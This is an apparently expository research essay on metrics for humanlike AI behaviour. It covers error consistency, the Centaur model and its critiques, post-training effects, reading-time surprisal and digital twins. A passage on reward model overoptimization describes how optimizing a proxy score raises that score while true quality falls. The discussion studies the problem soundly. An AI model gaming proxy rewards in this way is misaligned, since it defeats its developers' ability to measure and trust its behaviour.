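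Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 image-recognition networks. The people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. The pictures were silhouettes, line drawings, or objects with the texture of something else, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Errors were even more consistent between networks than between people. For the line drawings and the altered textures, the consistency between the networks' errors and people's errors was close to zero.

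Newer networks do better, and *LAION-C* (2025) reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for models trained on very large collections of web images. Perfect consistency isn't a realistic target, because people differ from each other too. With another set of images, *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) found an average κ of 0.489 between pairs of human observers, with a range of 0.150 to 0.812.

*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) points out that some of the gap between people and machines comes only from their difference in accuracy. In the silhouette experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, people were right 75% of the time on average and networks 54%. At those accuracies, κ can't exceed about 0.56, even if the network fails on every silhouette that the person gets wrong. κ is also noisy. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*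 (2025) concludes that the human-machine gap is probably real but that the measure isn't stable enough to rank models.

Like NLL, error consistency ignores style, but it isn't a proper score, so it is less safe to optimize. Suppose people are right 90% of the time on half of the images and 30% of the time on the other half. Two people whose errors are otherwise independent have a κ of 0.375. A network that is always right on the easy half and always wrong on the hard half has a κ of 0.60 with each of them. Training for the highest κ would therefore produce a system that exaggerates human difficulties. Any two mistakes on the same image also count as agreement, even if a network calls a cat a truck and a person calls it a dog.

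Geirhos and colleagues claim that consistent errors are necessary, but not sufficient, for two systems to share a strategy. They give the example of two sorting programs, Quicksort and Mergesort, which work differently but always give the same output.

### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, optimized a language model directly for NLL on human choices. They collected transcripts from 160 psychology experiments, with 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices, in a data set called Psych-101, and fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to predict the participants' responses. The training loss included only those responses, not the rest of the transcript, such as the instructions.

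They left the original parameters unchanged and trained a small set of additional ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. They trained for only one pass through the data, because longer training led to overfitting. Training the resulting model, Centaur, took about five days on a single graphics processor.

Binz and colleagues held out 10% of the participants in each experiment for the main test. Centaur's average negative log-likelihood (NLL) on these participants' choices was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama before fine-tuning. An NLL of 0.44 means the model typically gave a probability of about 64% to the response the person made, and 0.58 corresponds to about 56%.

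They also compared Centaur with 14 cognitive and statistical models, each designed for particular tasks. One, for example, assumes that people sort a new shape by comparing it with shapes they remember. These models had an average NLL of 0.56 on the experiments they covered. The table gives some of the results from the 2024 preprint.

| Experiment | Centaur | Llama | Task-specific model |
|---|---|---|---|
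| Sorting shapes | 0.539 | 0.582 | 0.611 |
| Choosing among four options with changing payoffs | 0.703 | 0.881 | 0.904 |
| Choosing between gambles | 0.427 | 0.534 | 0.656 |
| Choosing between two options over short or long games | 0.403 | 0.524 | 0.360 |
| Judging grammar | 1.436 | 1.995 | 1.413 |

Binz and colleagues write that Centaur performed best in all but one experiment, but the preprint's full table has two exceptions, shown in the last two rows here. In the grammar experiment, the best performer was only a lookup table of how often people gave each answer at each point in the session. Such a table can score well without modeling how people judge grammar if every participant faces a similar sequence of trials.

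The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the cognitive models, because each used a single set of parameters for all participants, while Centaur can pick up a person's habits from the earlier part of the transcript. Binz and colleagues examined this in two experiments, one on gambles and one on choosing between money now and money later. With the full transcript, Centaur scored much better than the estimated noise ceiling. Without the earlier responses, it reached only about half of the ceiling and did about as well as the cognitive models. Much of its advantage in these experiments therefore seems to come from seeing the participants' previous choices.

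### Tasks outside the training data

Centaur was trained on 10 million choices, so it might have learned only the habits that its training experiments produce. Binz and colleagues therefore tested it on experiments that differed increasingly from its training data.

The mildest test changed the story of a familiar task. Psych-101 contains a standard experiment in which participants choose spaceships that take them to planets with treasure, and the test used a version that other researchers had run with magic carpets. Another test added a third option to a task that has only two in Psych-101. The most distant test used logic questions based on a law-school entrance exam, and the training data included no studies of logical reasoning.

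| New task | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The cognitive model's 0.98 on the second task is close to the 1.10 expected from guessing among three options. Its parameters came from the two-option version, so the score is evidence that the parameters transferred badly rather than that the theory behind the model is wrong. The comparison with Llama is more informative because Llama and Centaur differ only in the fine-tuning.

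Centaur also improved predictions of response times, which its training did not score. People tend to respond more slowly when a choice is more uncertain, so Binz and colleagues used each model's uncertainty to predict nearly 4 million response times. Regressions based on Centaur accounted for 87% of the variation, compared with 75% for Llama and 77% for the cognitive models. The regressions also allowed for stable differences, such as some people being slower than others, which is probably why all three figures are high.

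These results are good evidence that optimizing NLL on many kinds of choices can produce substantive gains, though critics dispute how much Centaur has learned about the tasks themselves. Fine-tuning in general doesn't seem to explain the gains, because Binz and colleagues also tested versions of Llama that other developers had fine-tuned for following instructions, role-playing or reasoning, and none predicted people better than the original. Memorization of published data could also explain the gains. Binz and colleagues found no sign of memorization, but they checked only the text before the first human choice in each transcript.

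For all of these scores, the model is given the person's real history. In an open-loop simulation, the model generates a whole session by building on its own earlier choices, so an early mistake can affect every later choice. Binz and colleagues ran such simulations for three tasks. In one of them, Centaur earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8. They counted the two as equivalent because the difference was reliably below three points. That margin is fairly generous, since people's scores had a standard deviation of 2.9.

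### What post-training does to the fit

A base model is a language model that has only learned to predict text. Developers then post-train it to follow instructions, solve problems step by step or handle images. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) measured how post-training affects how well models predict human choices. Their new data set, Psych-201, contains 25,906,599 responses by 208,021 participants, about 3.5 times as many participants as Psych-101. It also includes more studies of children and of people from different countries.

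In one of its experiments, participants decide whether a string of letters is an English word. One participant correctly accepted "bloodshed" but rejected "seaplane". On the "seaplane" trial, a model that was 99% sure of the right answer would score 4.6, while one that was 80% sure would score 1.6 (lower is better). Training a model to give correct answers can therefore make it worse at predicting people who make mistakes.

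Binz and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with their post-trained versions. They report the difference in NLL as Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the individual scores.

| Kind of post-training | Average loss of fit (d) |
|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.11 |
| Reasoning | 0.14 |
| Vision | 0.07 |

These effects are small by the usual standards but very consistent. The base model did better in almost every direct comparison. The loss appeared in every kind of experiment and was largest in those on language and reasoning.

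Overconfidence can't fully explain the rise in NLL after post-training, because Binz and colleagues found that accuracy in predicting people's choices fell too. If post-training moves a model's probability for A from 70% to 90% while people still choose A 70% of the time, its NLL rises from 0.611 to 0.765, but its accuracy shouldn't fall because its best guess stays the same. Post-training must therefore also have changed which responses the models considered most likely.

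The loss has grown over successive generations of Qwen models. For instruction-following versions, the average d was 0.02 for Qwen2, 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same period. A firm that uses the newest assistant to predict its clerks' choices may therefore get worse predictions than it would from the base model the assistant was built from. However, this trend is from one family of models, and other developers' methods may have different effects.

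The transcript's format also matters. Post-trained models did consistently worse when Binz and colleagues put the transcripts into the chat format that developers recommend for them. The main results leave this format out, so the post-trained models lost even in a setup that favored them. Including facts about the participant, such as age and nationality, made almost no difference.

Post-training doesn't have to reduce a model's fit to human choices. On Psych-201 tasks it wasn't trained on, Centaur did better than its base model by an average d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10), so the true gain could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 0.5. Centaur was post-trained to predict what people do, whereas ordinary post-training mostly rewards answers that are correct or that users like.

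### Better at predicting text, worse at predicting readers

Base models are also trained on a likelihood score, since they learn to give high probability to the next word a person wrote. Studies of reading times have found that this training makes them better models of how people process language only up to a point.

These studies use a word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigns to the word given the preceding text. People tend to read surprising words more slowly. Researchers fit two regressions to reading times, one with surprisal and one without, and measure how much surprisal improves the log-likelihood.

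Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, found that this improvement peaked after about two billion training tokens for most of the models tested. With more training, the models kept getting better at predicting text, but their surprisals moved away from human expectations.

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, argue that the best fit is not tied to two billion training tokens. They trained small models and compared them with the Pythia family. The best fit came at very different points in training, but usually around the time the models suddenly developed specialized attention heads. Some of these components, for example, find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the word that followed it then will come next again. The pattern held in three of the four sets of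 reading data.

Switching off individual heads had mixed effects on the fit. But when Aoyama and Wilcox discouraged such heads from forming during training, the fit later declined less. They conclude that the formation of these heads changes what the model learns afterwards, and that the heads aren't directly responsible for most of the decline.

Part of the problem is probably that language models are trained on far more text than any person reads. Earlier studies that Aoyama and Wilcox describe found that larger models give unusually low surprisal to nouns, adjectives and names, and that the fit is especially poor for rare words. A name that appears thousands of times in a model's training data may still slow down a human reader. Limiting how much of the preceding text a model can use has also improved the fit. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026)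 is consistent with this, since an n-gram model predicts each word from only the few words before it.

This seems to conflict with Psych-201, where newer base models predict people better, but the tasks differ. In an experiment transcript, a more capable model can use the person's earlier responses to predict the next one. In the reading studies, the model has only the text, so greater capability mostly helps it predict the writer, who, unlike the reader, knew what was coming next.

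A likelihood score is proper only for the behavior it scores. A model could exactly match the probabilities of the words people write and still be a poor model of how people read.

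## How a trial-level score can mislead

A model can get a good negative log-likelihood (NLL) for reasons that have little to do with how people make the decisions it predicts, although slang and typos in its replies can't improve the score. A model that predicts people well also may not behave like them when it acts by itself.

### Answers the model has already seen

Suppose a model has memorized the sessions of a tenth of the test participants and assigns nearly 100% probability to every choice those people made. If its NLL on everyone else is 0.58, its average falls to 0.52, although it has learned nothing general about how people choose. The drop is about two fifths of the improvement that fine-tuning gave Centaur over Llama.

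This kind of contamination, where training data include the test data, was a real possibility for Centaur because Binz and colleagues used only experiments with publicly available trial-by-trial data, and Meta may have trained Llama on some of those data. The researchers checked for memorization with LogProber, which is based on how quickly a model becomes certain of the next word as it reads a text. They found no evidence of memorization in any type of experiment in Psych-101.

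There are other reasons to doubt that memorization explains Centaur's lead over Llama. The researchers wrote the transcripts by hand, so Llama probably hadn't seen them in that form. Centaur also started as a copy of Llama, so anything Llama had memorized would favor Centaur only if fine-tuning made it easier to use.

Testing on new participants doesn't rule out a milder form of the problem, because the questions they answer may already be in the training data. For example, the lookup table that did best in the grammar experiment would have no predictions for new sentences. A firm that wants predictions for new kinds of invoice should therefore leave some kinds of invoice, as well as some clerks, out of the training data.

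The problem also gets worse with time because Psych-101 is now public, and newer models may have trained on it. Binz and colleagues require people to request access to the test transcripts, but the original experiments' data remain public. The safest test uses an experiment run after the model's training cutoff.

### Prediction from earlier choices

Suppose clerks query every large travel invoice and pay every small one. The invoices arrive in batches, so nine times out of ten an invoice is the same size as the one before it. One model doesn't use the invoices at all and always assigns a 90% probability to the clerk repeating the last decision. Its NLL is 0.325, compared with 0.693 for assigning 50% to each option. If the firm shuffles the invoices before the clerks handle them, half of the decisions are repeats, and the model's NLL rises to 1.20.

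Centaur seems to get much of its score from such patterns. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu tested it with the task information and the choice history separated. Centaur beat the cognitive models even when it was given no psychological task, but it did worse than those models on other tasks when the choice history was missing.

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered the transcripts for the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. In one version, they deleted the instructions and kept the description of each trial. In another, they replaced the instructions with an instruction to always output J. In the most extreme version, they deleted everything except the keys the participant had pressed.

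| What Centaur read | Tasks on which it beat the cognitive model |
|---|---|
| Original transcript | 4 of 4 |
| No instructions | 4 of 4 |
| Misleading instructions | 4 of 4 |
| Only the keys pressed | 2 of 4 |

Centaur also beat Llama on two of the four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading. But on every task, Centaur scored significantly better with the original transcripts than with any altered version, so it makes some use of the other text.

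Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. Their two milder alterations are weak evidence for this. In one task, participants decide whether to plant trees. Even without instructions, a line of the transcript gives a tree's leafiness, the garden, the key the participant pressed and the points planting the tree would have earned. A psychologist who read 20 such lines could probably work out the task.

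The misleading instruction has another problem. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict what participants do. Once a participant who was told to press J has pressed other keys several times, a good predictor should conclude that this person isn't following the instruction, so ignoring it is correct behavior for Centaur.

The result from the version with only the keys is harder to dismiss, because nobody could tell from a list of letters that the task was about trees. Part of the explanation may be that the cognitive models, with their single set of parameters, couldn't adjust to a participant who pressed the same key 80% of the time, whereas a model given only the keys could.

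People have habits, so a good model of people should use their earlier choices. But its whole score shouldn't be credited to what it has learned about the task. To check how much should be, the firm can fit a second model to the clerks' past decisions alone and see how much better the first model does. In the travel example, history alone lowers the NLL from 0.693 to 0.325, and only a model that has learned the rule about size can remove the remaining 0.325.

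### Good predictions, poor sessions

A model that predicts well from people's real histories can still do badly in an open-loop simulation, where it has to continue from its own choices.

Suppose a task has two options. The first gives a reward 80% of the time and the second 20%, and after 50 trials the odds swap without warning. A person picks the first option for 55 trials, notices the change, and picks the second for the remaining 45. One model predicts the person's first choice with 50% probability for each option, then always assigns 98% to whichever option the person chose last. Another always assigns 90% to the option that is currently more likely to give a reward.

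| | NLL on the person's choices | Average number of rewards in 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Model that copies the last choice | 0.07 | 50 |
| Model that favors the better option | 0.22 | 74 |
| The person's choices | | 77 |

The copying model predicts the person very well because it is badly wrong on only one trial, when the person switches. When it runs by itself, it starts with a random option and switches about twice per session, at times unrelated to the rewards. It never switches in about one session in seven. The other model predicts worse but adapts when the odds change, which is what the task was designed to measure.

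*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) uses a copying model to make the same point and reports a similar gap in Centaur. On this task, Centaur predicted choices better than Llama did. But in 32 sessions it generated itself, Centaur adapted only weakly after the odds changed. In some sessions it kept choosing the same option to the end, and in others it seemed to choose at random. Llama's own sessions came closer to the expected pattern.

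The reference choices for this comparison came from a simple learning model, so the result doesn't directly measure how much Centaur differs from people. However, earlier research shows that people change their choices several trials after such a swap, so sessions without any change are a real failure.

Namazova and colleagues used human data for their other two tasks. In the horizon task, participants choose between two slot machines. After four trials on which the experimenter picks the machine, they get either one free choice or six. People explore more when they have six, because they can still use what they learn. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a task-specific model, but when it did the task itself, it didn't explore more with six choices. Its share of good choices also didn't rise over the six trials, whereas people's did.

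The third task was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by an unstated rule that changes from time to time. Centaur, which had not been trained on this test, stuck with wrong rules and abandoned right ones much more often than people did. But a task-specific model also predicted people's choices better than Centaur did, so comparing the two models' NLL would have indicated a problem.

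Binz and colleagues reported much better open-loop results. On the horizon task, Centaur earned about as much as people and had a similar tendency to choose options it had little information about. This partly conflicts with Namazova and colleagues' result. The teams used different statistics, and a simulated participant can earn as much as a person without exploring more when it has more choices left. But both teams set out to measure exploration, so the different statistics may not fully explain the disagreement.

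Their strongest open-loop result comes from the two-step task, which Namazova and colleagues didn't test. Participants choose between two spaceships, each of which usually flies to its own planet but goes to the other one 30% of the time. Suppose a ship takes the rare route and the participant finds treasure. Someone who simply repeats what paid off will choose the same ship again, while someone who plans will choose the other ship because it usually flies to that planet. Some people mostly repeat, some mostly plan, and others mix the two. Centaur's sessions varied in the same way, and their distribution had two peaks, as in the human data. A model of the average participant would not have reproduced this variation.

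Mathematically, a perfect NLL does guarantee humanlike sessions. If the task responds to people and the model in the same way, then for sessions of T trials

KL(human sessions ‖ model sessions) = T × (model's NLL − best possible NLL)

where the best possible NLL is that of a model that knows the human probabilities after every history. The gap per trial can look negligible and still matter. A gap of 0.05 over 100 trials adds up to 5 nats, which allows the two sets of sessions to differ almost completely. For most experiments nobody knows the best possible NLL, so nobody knows how large the gap is.

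The NLL also covers only the histories that people produced. Few people stick with a losing option for 40 trials, so a model's predictions after such a run have almost no effect on its score. When the model generates its own choices, it may get stuck in such a run.

### Predicting people and acting like them

An experienced auditor may know which mismatched invoices tired clerks will pay by mistake, so she could predict their decisions as well as any model. But if she handled the invoices herself, she would query all of them, including the ones she knew the clerks would pay.

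A language model can have the same combination of abilities. It might predict clerks almost perfectly when the prompt contains a transcript of their decisions, but pay every invoice when the prompt tells it to process invoices. A good NLL would then show that the system contains a good model of clerks, but not that the system behaves like a clerk.

The two coincide when the system acts on the probabilities the researchers scored. Namazova and colleagues drew each of Centaur's simulated choices from its predicted probabilities. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) did the same with 25 simulated participants per experiment, using prompts in the format of Centaur's training data. Both studies used a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

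Small changes at deployment can make a model's choices differ from the probabilities that were scored. If a model gives querying a 90% probability, lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes it query 98.8% of the time, and a temperature of 0 makes it always query. The model would then never make the payments that clerks sometimes make, but the NLL that the firm measured would stay the same. Choices can also change if the firm keeps the best of several outputs, lets the model reason before it answers, or deploys a post-trained assistant after scoring only its base model.

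The firm can avoid most of these problems by scoring what the system does as configured for work. It would give the system each invoice many times, count how often it queries or pays, and use those frequencies as the probabilities. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, used this method because they couldn't get probabilities from some of the commercial models they tested. They collected 150 answers for each of 300 human decisions. The frequencies describe the system only at the settings used. Da Pelo and colleagues set the temperature to 0, where answers should hardly vary, so their figures are weak evidence about the same models at a temperature of 1.

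### Prediction without a shared mechanism

A system that acts as people do may still arrive at its choices differently. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur is on a path toward a "unified model of behavior sans cognition". In their view, a theory of cognition has to propose mechanisms that rule out some behavior. For example, no serious theory allows people to remember long lists of words better than short ones. They expect that Centaur's method could fit made-up data with that pattern just as well as it fits real data. If so, a good fit to human data is weak evidence that the model works as people do.

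They add that Centaur is frozen after training, whereas people keep learning, and that its task differs somewhat from the one people performed. Centaur reads a written description of each trial, but many participants looked at pictures or responded under time pressure. Nobody has given people the text-only versions for comparison.

Da Pelo and colleagues also warn against inferring humanlike mechanisms from humanlike behavior, which they call the "ascription fallacy." They listed four features that researchers attribute to people in the two-step task: learning gradually from each reward, planning with the odds of each route, holding information in memory, and having limited memory. They gave Centaur credit only for holding information in memory. Its structure scored 0.17 out of 1, while its match to human behavior scored 0.96.

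The structural score depends on debatable choices. Da Pelo and colleagues gave Centaur no credit for learning from rewards because its weights don't change during a session. But each reward becomes part of the transcript and can change the next prediction, and the network might compute something like a gradual update as it processes the transcript. They also gave no credit for planning, because Centaur has no explicit representation of the odds. They judged this from its general design, without examining its internal activity.

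They then tried to show that a good NLL doesn't require humanlike mechanisms. They gave five general-purpose language models a file describing the two-step task's rewards and measured how well the models predicted human choices. The NLLs ranged from 0.54 to 0.58, compared with published figures of 0.51 for Centaur and 0.61 for a cognitive model.

A control test undermines this comparison. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed information about the current trial's reward from the file, the NLL rose to 0.669 for one model and 0.688 for another, barely better than the 0.693 for guessing. Centaur learns a trial's reward only after the choice, as the participants did. Most of the general-purpose models' score therefore seems to have come from information that no participant had when choosing. This is also contamination, but the leak is in the prompt instead of the training data. A trial-level score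 can mislead even without such a leak, since the copying model also predicts well without anything like human learning.

Binz and colleagues' paper came out before both critiques, but one of its experiments could be used in a reply. Participants guessed how people and artificial agents with matched statistics would behave in economic games. Centaur was right 64% of the time about the people and 35% about the artificial agents, and the original participants had shown a similar difference. So the finished model doesn't predict every kind of player equally well. But Orr and colleagues' objection is about what the training method could fit, and a copy of Llama trained on artificial agents' choices might well learn to predict those choices.

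The reply also includes evidence from brain scans. Binz and colleagues used recordings of 94 people who each made 300 choices in the two-step task. They fitted regressions to predict the activity in each region of a person's brain from Centaur's internal vectors before each choice and after each reward. Centaur's vectors predicted this activity better than Llama's, and much better than the variables of a cognitive model. In a second test, with five people reading sentences, Centaur's advantage over Llama averaged only 0.007 in correlation (p = 0.045).

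Fine-tuning on choices therefore made Centaur's internal activity more useful for predicting brain activity, at least in the two-step task, even though the training data contained no brain scans. But the best predictions were for the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, and participants pressed the buttons with their right hands. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Centaur's skill at predicting choices may explain this. They also found an advantage in the accumbens, where the original study had found signals related to unexpected rewards, so the match isn't only about hand movements.

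Da Pelo and colleagues object that a model and a brain can have similar signals because both respond to the same events, even if they perform different computations. They raise a similar objection to Centaur's success at predicting response times. Any model that matches people's choice probabilities also captures how uncertain they were, so it will predict some of the differences in speed. The response times then provide little independent evidence about the mechanism.

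Both objections are sound, but another of their experiments is less convincing. They showed general-purpose models an example, then had them write down activity values for 14 brain regions at each decision. They report that such models can reach high alignment with real scans. A model can do well on that test by learning which regions are usually more active than others. This knowledge wouldn't help with Binz and colleagues' test, which was about how activity within a single region changed over time.

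Some of the dispute is about how strongly to describe the result. *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, an announcement from the lead researchers' institute, Helmholtz Munich, presents Centaur as both explaining how people think and reliably predicting what they do. The published paper makes a weaker claim and leaves the step from Centaur to a unified theory of cognition to future research.

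It also shows how a model that explains nothing by itself can help researchers find an explanation. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. The researchers asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to propose a strategy people might be using, and turned its answer into a small mathematical model. They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the small model didn't. In those cases, people had preferred the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. Once this tendency was added, the small model fit the choices about as well as Centaur did, and researchers could read its two-part strategy from the equation.

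## Raising one score and watching the others

Retraining a discriminator and fine-tuning on human choices both helped a great deal. But the studies of discriminators, feature-space distances and trial-level scores used different models, tasks and amounts of training, so we can't tell from them which measure would stay valid longer under equal optimization. To find out, researchers would have to train copies of one model, each on a different measure, until every copy had moved equally far from the original. They would then check how each copy's scores had changed on the measures it wasn't trained on.

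### A template from chatbot training

Developers often train chatbots to score well on a reward model, a network that has learned to predict which of two answers people prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), three OpenAI researchers measured how long this training keeps improving the answers. Collecting human preferences at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained other reward models, the proxies, on 90% of those labels. They then optimized answers for a proxy's score while tracking the score from the original reward model, the reference reward.

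The proxy's score kept rising, while the reference reward rose, leveled off and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the starting model. The gain in reference reward followed these formulas:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes how much the optimization helps at first, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors outweigh that benefit. For best-of-n, the reference reward peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at a divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 150 samples. The whole gain is gone by 16 nats. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

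If each humanlikeness measure produced a curve like this, researchers could rank the measures by how far optimization can move a system before the reference score starts to fall.

### The same experiment for humanlikeness

For the invoice system, the experiment would have five steps:

1. Fine-tune one model on the clerks' decisions and notes, and make a copy for each measure.
2. Train every copy with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm. One copy gets a judge's verdicts as its reward, and the others get a frozen discriminator, a retrained discriminator, a feature-space distance or a trial-level score.
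3. Save each copy when its divergence from the starting model reaches 1, 4, 16 and 64 nats.
4. Score every saved copy on all the measures.
5. Compare every saved copy with new decisions and notes from clerks, on invoices that nobody used in training.

The algorithm has to be the same because KL is a poor way to compare different optimizers. In the 2022 experiment, reinforcement learning increased KL far more than best-of-n did for the same improvement. Even with one algorithm, KL counts every change, whether or not it matters. Suppose the starting model queries 99% of mismatched invoices and puts typos in 1% of its notes. Lowering the query rate to the clerks' 90% adds 0.14 nats of KL, while raising the typo rate to their 30% adds 0.78 nats. The researchers should therefore report KL separately for the decisions and the notes.

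These experiments also need several optimization budgets, because a small budget may favor crude tricks. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. With small KL budgets, models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not stop the later decline.

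The trial-level score needs some care when it becomes a reward. The obvious choice is to give the system 1 point when its decision matches the clerk's. But a system that always queries would match 90% of the time, while one that copied the clerks' frequencies would match only 82% of the time. The fix is to draw two decisions from the system, y₁ and y₂, and compare them with the clerk's decision h:

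reward = [y₁ = h] + [y₂ = h] − [y₁ = y₂]

Each bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The average reward is Σp² − Σ(p − q)², where p and q are the human and system probabilities, so it is highest when p and q are equal. Copying the clerks' frequencies now earns 0.82, and always querying earns 0.80.

A fair comparison must also equalize the amount of human data behind each measure. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 experiment with a larger stand-in for the humans and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They also proved, for a simplified model with independent, normally distributed rewards, that the true gain can't grow faster than

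√min(K, ln M)

where K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, and constants are left out. Once K exceeds ln M, further optimization can't raise this limit, and 500 times as much data raises it by only about 40%. The best gains in their experiments grew with M roughly as predicted, though for the smallest proxy a formula with ln M instead of its square root fit almost as well.

A judge fitted to 500 human verdicts might therefore fail sooner than a discriminator trained on 100,000 human messages only because it had less data. Researchers can give both the same data, but they can't do this for a prompted language model, whose knowledge of human writing comes from its original training.

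Retraining a measure during the run should delay the peak. The 2022 paper derives that, under reinforcement learning, k rounds of retraining on fresh labels add βd ln k to the reference reward. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which the paper didn't test. Retraining also doesn't fix the problems that α captures, such as selecting outputs that score well by chance.

### The nearest existing comparisons

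No published study seems to have run this experiment on humanlikeness measures. Wang and colleagues came closest. They trained copies of one model with the same algorithm on different rewards, but apparently didn't match KL. Besides the Turing and similarity rewards, they tried the log-probability of the person's real reply, which resembles a trial-level score. A language-model judge rated replies from the model trained on log-probability below those from the other two. This is weak evidence against likelihood as a target, because the judge used almost the same instructions as the Turing reward and no human raters saw the log-probability version.

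Other researchers report many scores for finished systems. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) scores simulated users with a fixed classifier based on 19 behavioral features and with a language-model judge, among other measures. In *MIMESIS* (2026), a trained 9-billion-parameter simulator scored 94.0 on an index of behavioral fidelity, compared with 80.6 for the best competitor, Claude Opus 5. But on a test of how well simulators keep to a persona, the trained simulator scored 99.4 and GPT-5.5 scored 99.3, so that test can no longer distinguish them. Results like these show where measures disagree, but not which score a developer could raise without improving anything else.

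They also don't settle which of the other scores to watch. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) compared simulated and real messages on nine simple measures, including typo rate, word length and sentiment. Only some of the nine appeared to indicate how good the assistants trained with the simulators were. The firm should therefore also measure how well the system does the job it wants done, such as predicting which invoices clerks will query next month.

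### Personas and participant facts

There is some evidence that two measures can respond differently to prompting. Prompting GPT-4.5 to adopt an invented persona raised its win rate with human judges from 36% to 73%. Binz and colleagues gave models true information about people and found almost no effect on how well the models predicted those people's choices.

A short interview placed before each transcript in Psych-201 gave the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results, where available. Its effect on the negative log-likelihood ranged from d = −0.02, a slight loss of fit, to d = 0.02, a slight gain. For comparison, training models to follow instructions worsened the fit by d = 0.11 on average. The interview didn't help even in studies of development, where age is known to affect behavior.

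The two manipulations differ in almost every respect, so comparing them gives only suggestive, uncontrolled evidence that personas change just the surface. One persona was fictional and included instructions on how to write, while the other consisted of facts and had no style instructions. The models, tasks and units of measurement also differed. The transcripts already contained each participant's earlier responses, so adding an age or a diagnosis may have given the model little new information.

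A controlled version would be easy to run. Researchers could use the same model for both tasks, prepending the slang-using persona to the Psych-201 transcripts and using the factual interviews in a Turing test. If the persona raised the Turing test win rate but left the prediction of choices unchanged, that would be much stronger evidence that the persona works through style.

### Digital twins

A digital twin is a language model that is given detailed information about a real person and asked to answer questions as that person would. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) built twins by giving GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions. The people and their twins then completed 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article.

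Peng and colleagues scored the twins in two main ways. Accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's, as a fraction of the answer scale. Correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than other people had twins who gave higher answers than other twins.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.001 |
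| Model with no information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The personal information more than doubled the correlation but barely changed the accuracy. Suppose two people with the same demographics answer 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. A model given only their demographics might answer 3 for both, and the full twins might answer 3 and 5. All four answers are off by one point, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order.

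A correlation of 0.197 is still low, and the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The full twins' answers were also closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. A developer who looked only at accuracy could easily miss these problems, because 75% seems high even though random answers reach 63%.

Setting the temperature to 0 produced the highest correlation of any configuration (0.232), so choosing settings by this score would favor twins whose answers never vary.

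Peng and colleagues also tried Centaur as the basis for the twins, and it did worse than GPT-4.1. This is one of the few cases where researchers optimized a model for a trial-level score and others then tested it on new measures of individual behavior. But Centaur was built from an older Llama model, so the result may reflect the difference between Llama and GPT-4.1. A comparison with the original Llama would show whether the fine-tuning helped.

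### Items on which the models disagree

Two models can get similar scores because the test contains few questions they answer differently. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) proposed choosing questions on which the models disagree. Any human answer to such a question is evidence against at least one of the models.

For models A and B and two possible answers a and b, the controversy score of an item x is

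c(x) = min{p_A(a), 1 − p_A(b), p_B(b), 1 − p_B(a)}

where p_A(a) is the probability that model A gives to answer a. The score is high only if A is confident of a and rejects b, while B is confident of b and rejects a.

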